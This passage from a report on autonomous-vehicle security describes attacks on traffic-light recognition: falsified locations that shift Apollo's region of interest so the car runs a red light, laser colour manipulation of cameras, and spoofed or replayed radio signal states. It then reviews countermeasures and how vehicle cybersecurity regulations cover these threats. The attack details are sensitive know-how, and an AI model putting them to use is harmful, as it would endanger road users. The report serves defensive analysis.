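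The simulated road had two junctions in a row, with a red light at the first and a green one at the second, both visible to the camera. The false location moved the region of interest so that it left out the red light but still included the green one behind it. Apollo read the green light's colour correctly but applied it to the first junction and drove on.

The attack needed a fairly precise error. The car still stopped if the shift was too small, because the red light stayed in the region, or too large, because both lights fell outside it. The sideways shifts that worked in at least 80% of runs covered a band only 1.5 metres wide. The attack also failed if it began too late, because Apollo had already decided to stop. If it began too early, the car could leave the road while correcting for an error that didn't exist.

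With the best settings, the attack succeeded every time, but Tang and colleagues ran each setting only five times. An attack that works 55% of the time would succeed in all five runs about 5% of the time. They also found the best settings by trying many, which tends to favour lucky results.

In a second scenario, the first light was green. The researchers moved the region to a place with no lights, so the detector reported "unknown". Because Apollo's map showed a light ahead, the car stopped at the green light. This attack also worked in all five runs with the best setting.

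In the experiment, a program inside Apollo 5.0 changed the coordinates before the car's software used them, without a real car or false satellite signals. Tang and colleagues assumed that an attacker following the car could control its location completely. This assumption is plausible only for a car that relies on satellite positioning alone, and Apollo normally combines it with lidar. Earlier work had shifted such a combined position by as much as 10 metres, but the researchers left testing the two attacks together to future work.

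A larger region of interest would make it harder to exclude the right light, but it would also include more wrong ones. Checking the light's apparent size might help, because a light at the next junction looks smaller than the map predicts for the near one.

### Signal states sent by radio

A traffic light can also transmit its state to approaching cars by radio. This signal doesn't pass through the camera or the recognition model, so a laser, a poster or a backdoor in the model can't alter it.

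When traffic lights report their colour to cars by radio, the radio link becomes a new weakness. An attacker could send a false "green", or record a genuine one and replay it when the light is red. A digital signature exposes an invented message but not a replayed one, so the message also needs a timestamp that the car can check. An attacker who can't forge messages may still be able to block them, and a car that then falls back on its camera is as exposed to colour manipulation as before.

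The message must also apply to the right lane. A car that uses its location to match messages to lanes could obey a genuine message meant for a different light, the same mistake as in the region-of-interest attack.

### When the sources disagree

All these comparisons need a rule for when two sources conflict. The usual rule is to treat an uncertain signal as red, as Apollo did when it detected no light in the region of interest.

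This rule makes some failed attacks harmless. When Yan and colleagues aimed lasers at five cameras to make red lights look green, Apollo reported a false green in about 20% of cases and lost the light in another 33%, where a car that stops for a lost light would have stopped correctly. At a green light, the same rule helps the attacker. Apollo reported a false red in 42% of cases and lost the light in 36%, so the car would have stopped needlessly in about 78%.

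Needless stops also happen without an attack. Suppose each of two cameras independently misreads 1% of lights, and the car goes only if both report green. The chance that both misread a red light as green is at most 0.01%. But the chance that at least one misreads a green light, causing a needless stop, rises from 1% with one camera to about 2% with two.

Even a low rate of needless stops adds up over a fleet. If a check wrongly stops a car at one green light in 1,000, a taxi that passes 50 green lights a day makes a needless stop every 20 days on average. A fleet of 3,000 such taxis makes 150 needless stops a day, and each one could lead to a rear-end collision.

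The car can respond to a conflict by slowing down while it collects more evidence, instead of stopping or ignoring the conflict. Slowing from 50 to 30 kilometres per hour reduces the distance it needs for a hard stop, including a half-second delay, from 20.7 metres to 9.1. If the light proves to be green, the car has lost only a few seconds. Slowing down won't help if the attack continues until the car reaches the stop line, unless the car treats a lasting conflict as a reason to stop.

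### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity requirements that a manufacturer must meet before it can sell a vehicle type in countries that apply the regulation. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, the regulation covers passenger cars, goods vehicles, and some trailers and quads.

The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) requires an "exhaustive risk assessment" for each vehicle type, protection against the risks it identifies, and tests of that protection before approval. An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. None of them mentions light aimed at a camera, a traffic light or a sign. These are the closest:

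| Threat in the annex | Listed protection | Relevance to colour attacks |
|---|---|---|
| False messages, including satellite positioning | Verify that messages are authentic | Covers the false locations behind the region-of-interest attack |
| Malicious messages from roadside equipment | Verify that messages are authentic | Covers false signal states sent by radio |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | Might include a camera, but the protection doesn't fit |
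| Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | Close in meaning, but a laser needs no access to the car |

The annex also suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data, though it does so under threats to stored vehicle data.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk", so they can't ignore light-based attacks just because the list omits them. But manufacturers judge which risks are relevant, subject to the approval authority's assessment, and the regulation sets no test with lasers or infrared lamps. It requires vehicles to keep data that help investigators analyse an attack, but doesn't specify that the data must include camera images.

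Even the listed protections can be hard to apply. According to a UN meeting report reproduced on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, an expert from the engineering association SAE International argued in January 2023 that the annex should not give satellite signals as an example until cryptographic authentication was widely available in production. The text published in 2025 still includes the example.

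ISO/SAE 21434, the main international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, describes how a company should manage cybersecurity risks. SAE International's *Road Vehicles* (2021), the official summary, states that the standard does not prescribe specific technologies or solutions. A carmaker can therefore follow it without fitting an infrared filter or a second camera, if its risk assessment supports that decision.

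ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a camera can't interpret a scene correctly. The introduction to the standard, *Road vehicles* (2022), includes the weaknesses of AI algorithms in its scope but assigns attacks to ISO/SAE 21434. ISO's summary also explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats, as does ISO's approved plan for a revised edition.

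The same weakness can therefore fall under two standards. ISO 21448 covers a car that misreads a red light because a low sun tints the image, while ISO/SAE 21434 covers the same error when a laser causes the tint. A company that gives the two standards to separate teams could test its cameras thoroughly against low sun but not against lasers.

American guidance comes closer to naming the problem. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) is not binding, as the law firm Hunton explains in *NHTSA Publishes Final Cybersecurity Best Practices*. According to a clause quoted in *NHTSA Updates US Cybersecurity Guidelines for Vehicles*, by the security company Upstream, manufacturers should consider altered road signs, camera blinding and attempts to trigger false detections in machine learning. The clause doesn't mention changes to a traffic light's colour.

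In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, which set common safety requirements and a shared method for checking that vehicles meet them (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists the new UN regulation as number 185 and notes that late amendments changed its requirements for fallback behaviour and data recording. Those requirements could affect how a car responds to conflicting signals and what evidence it keeps afterwards.
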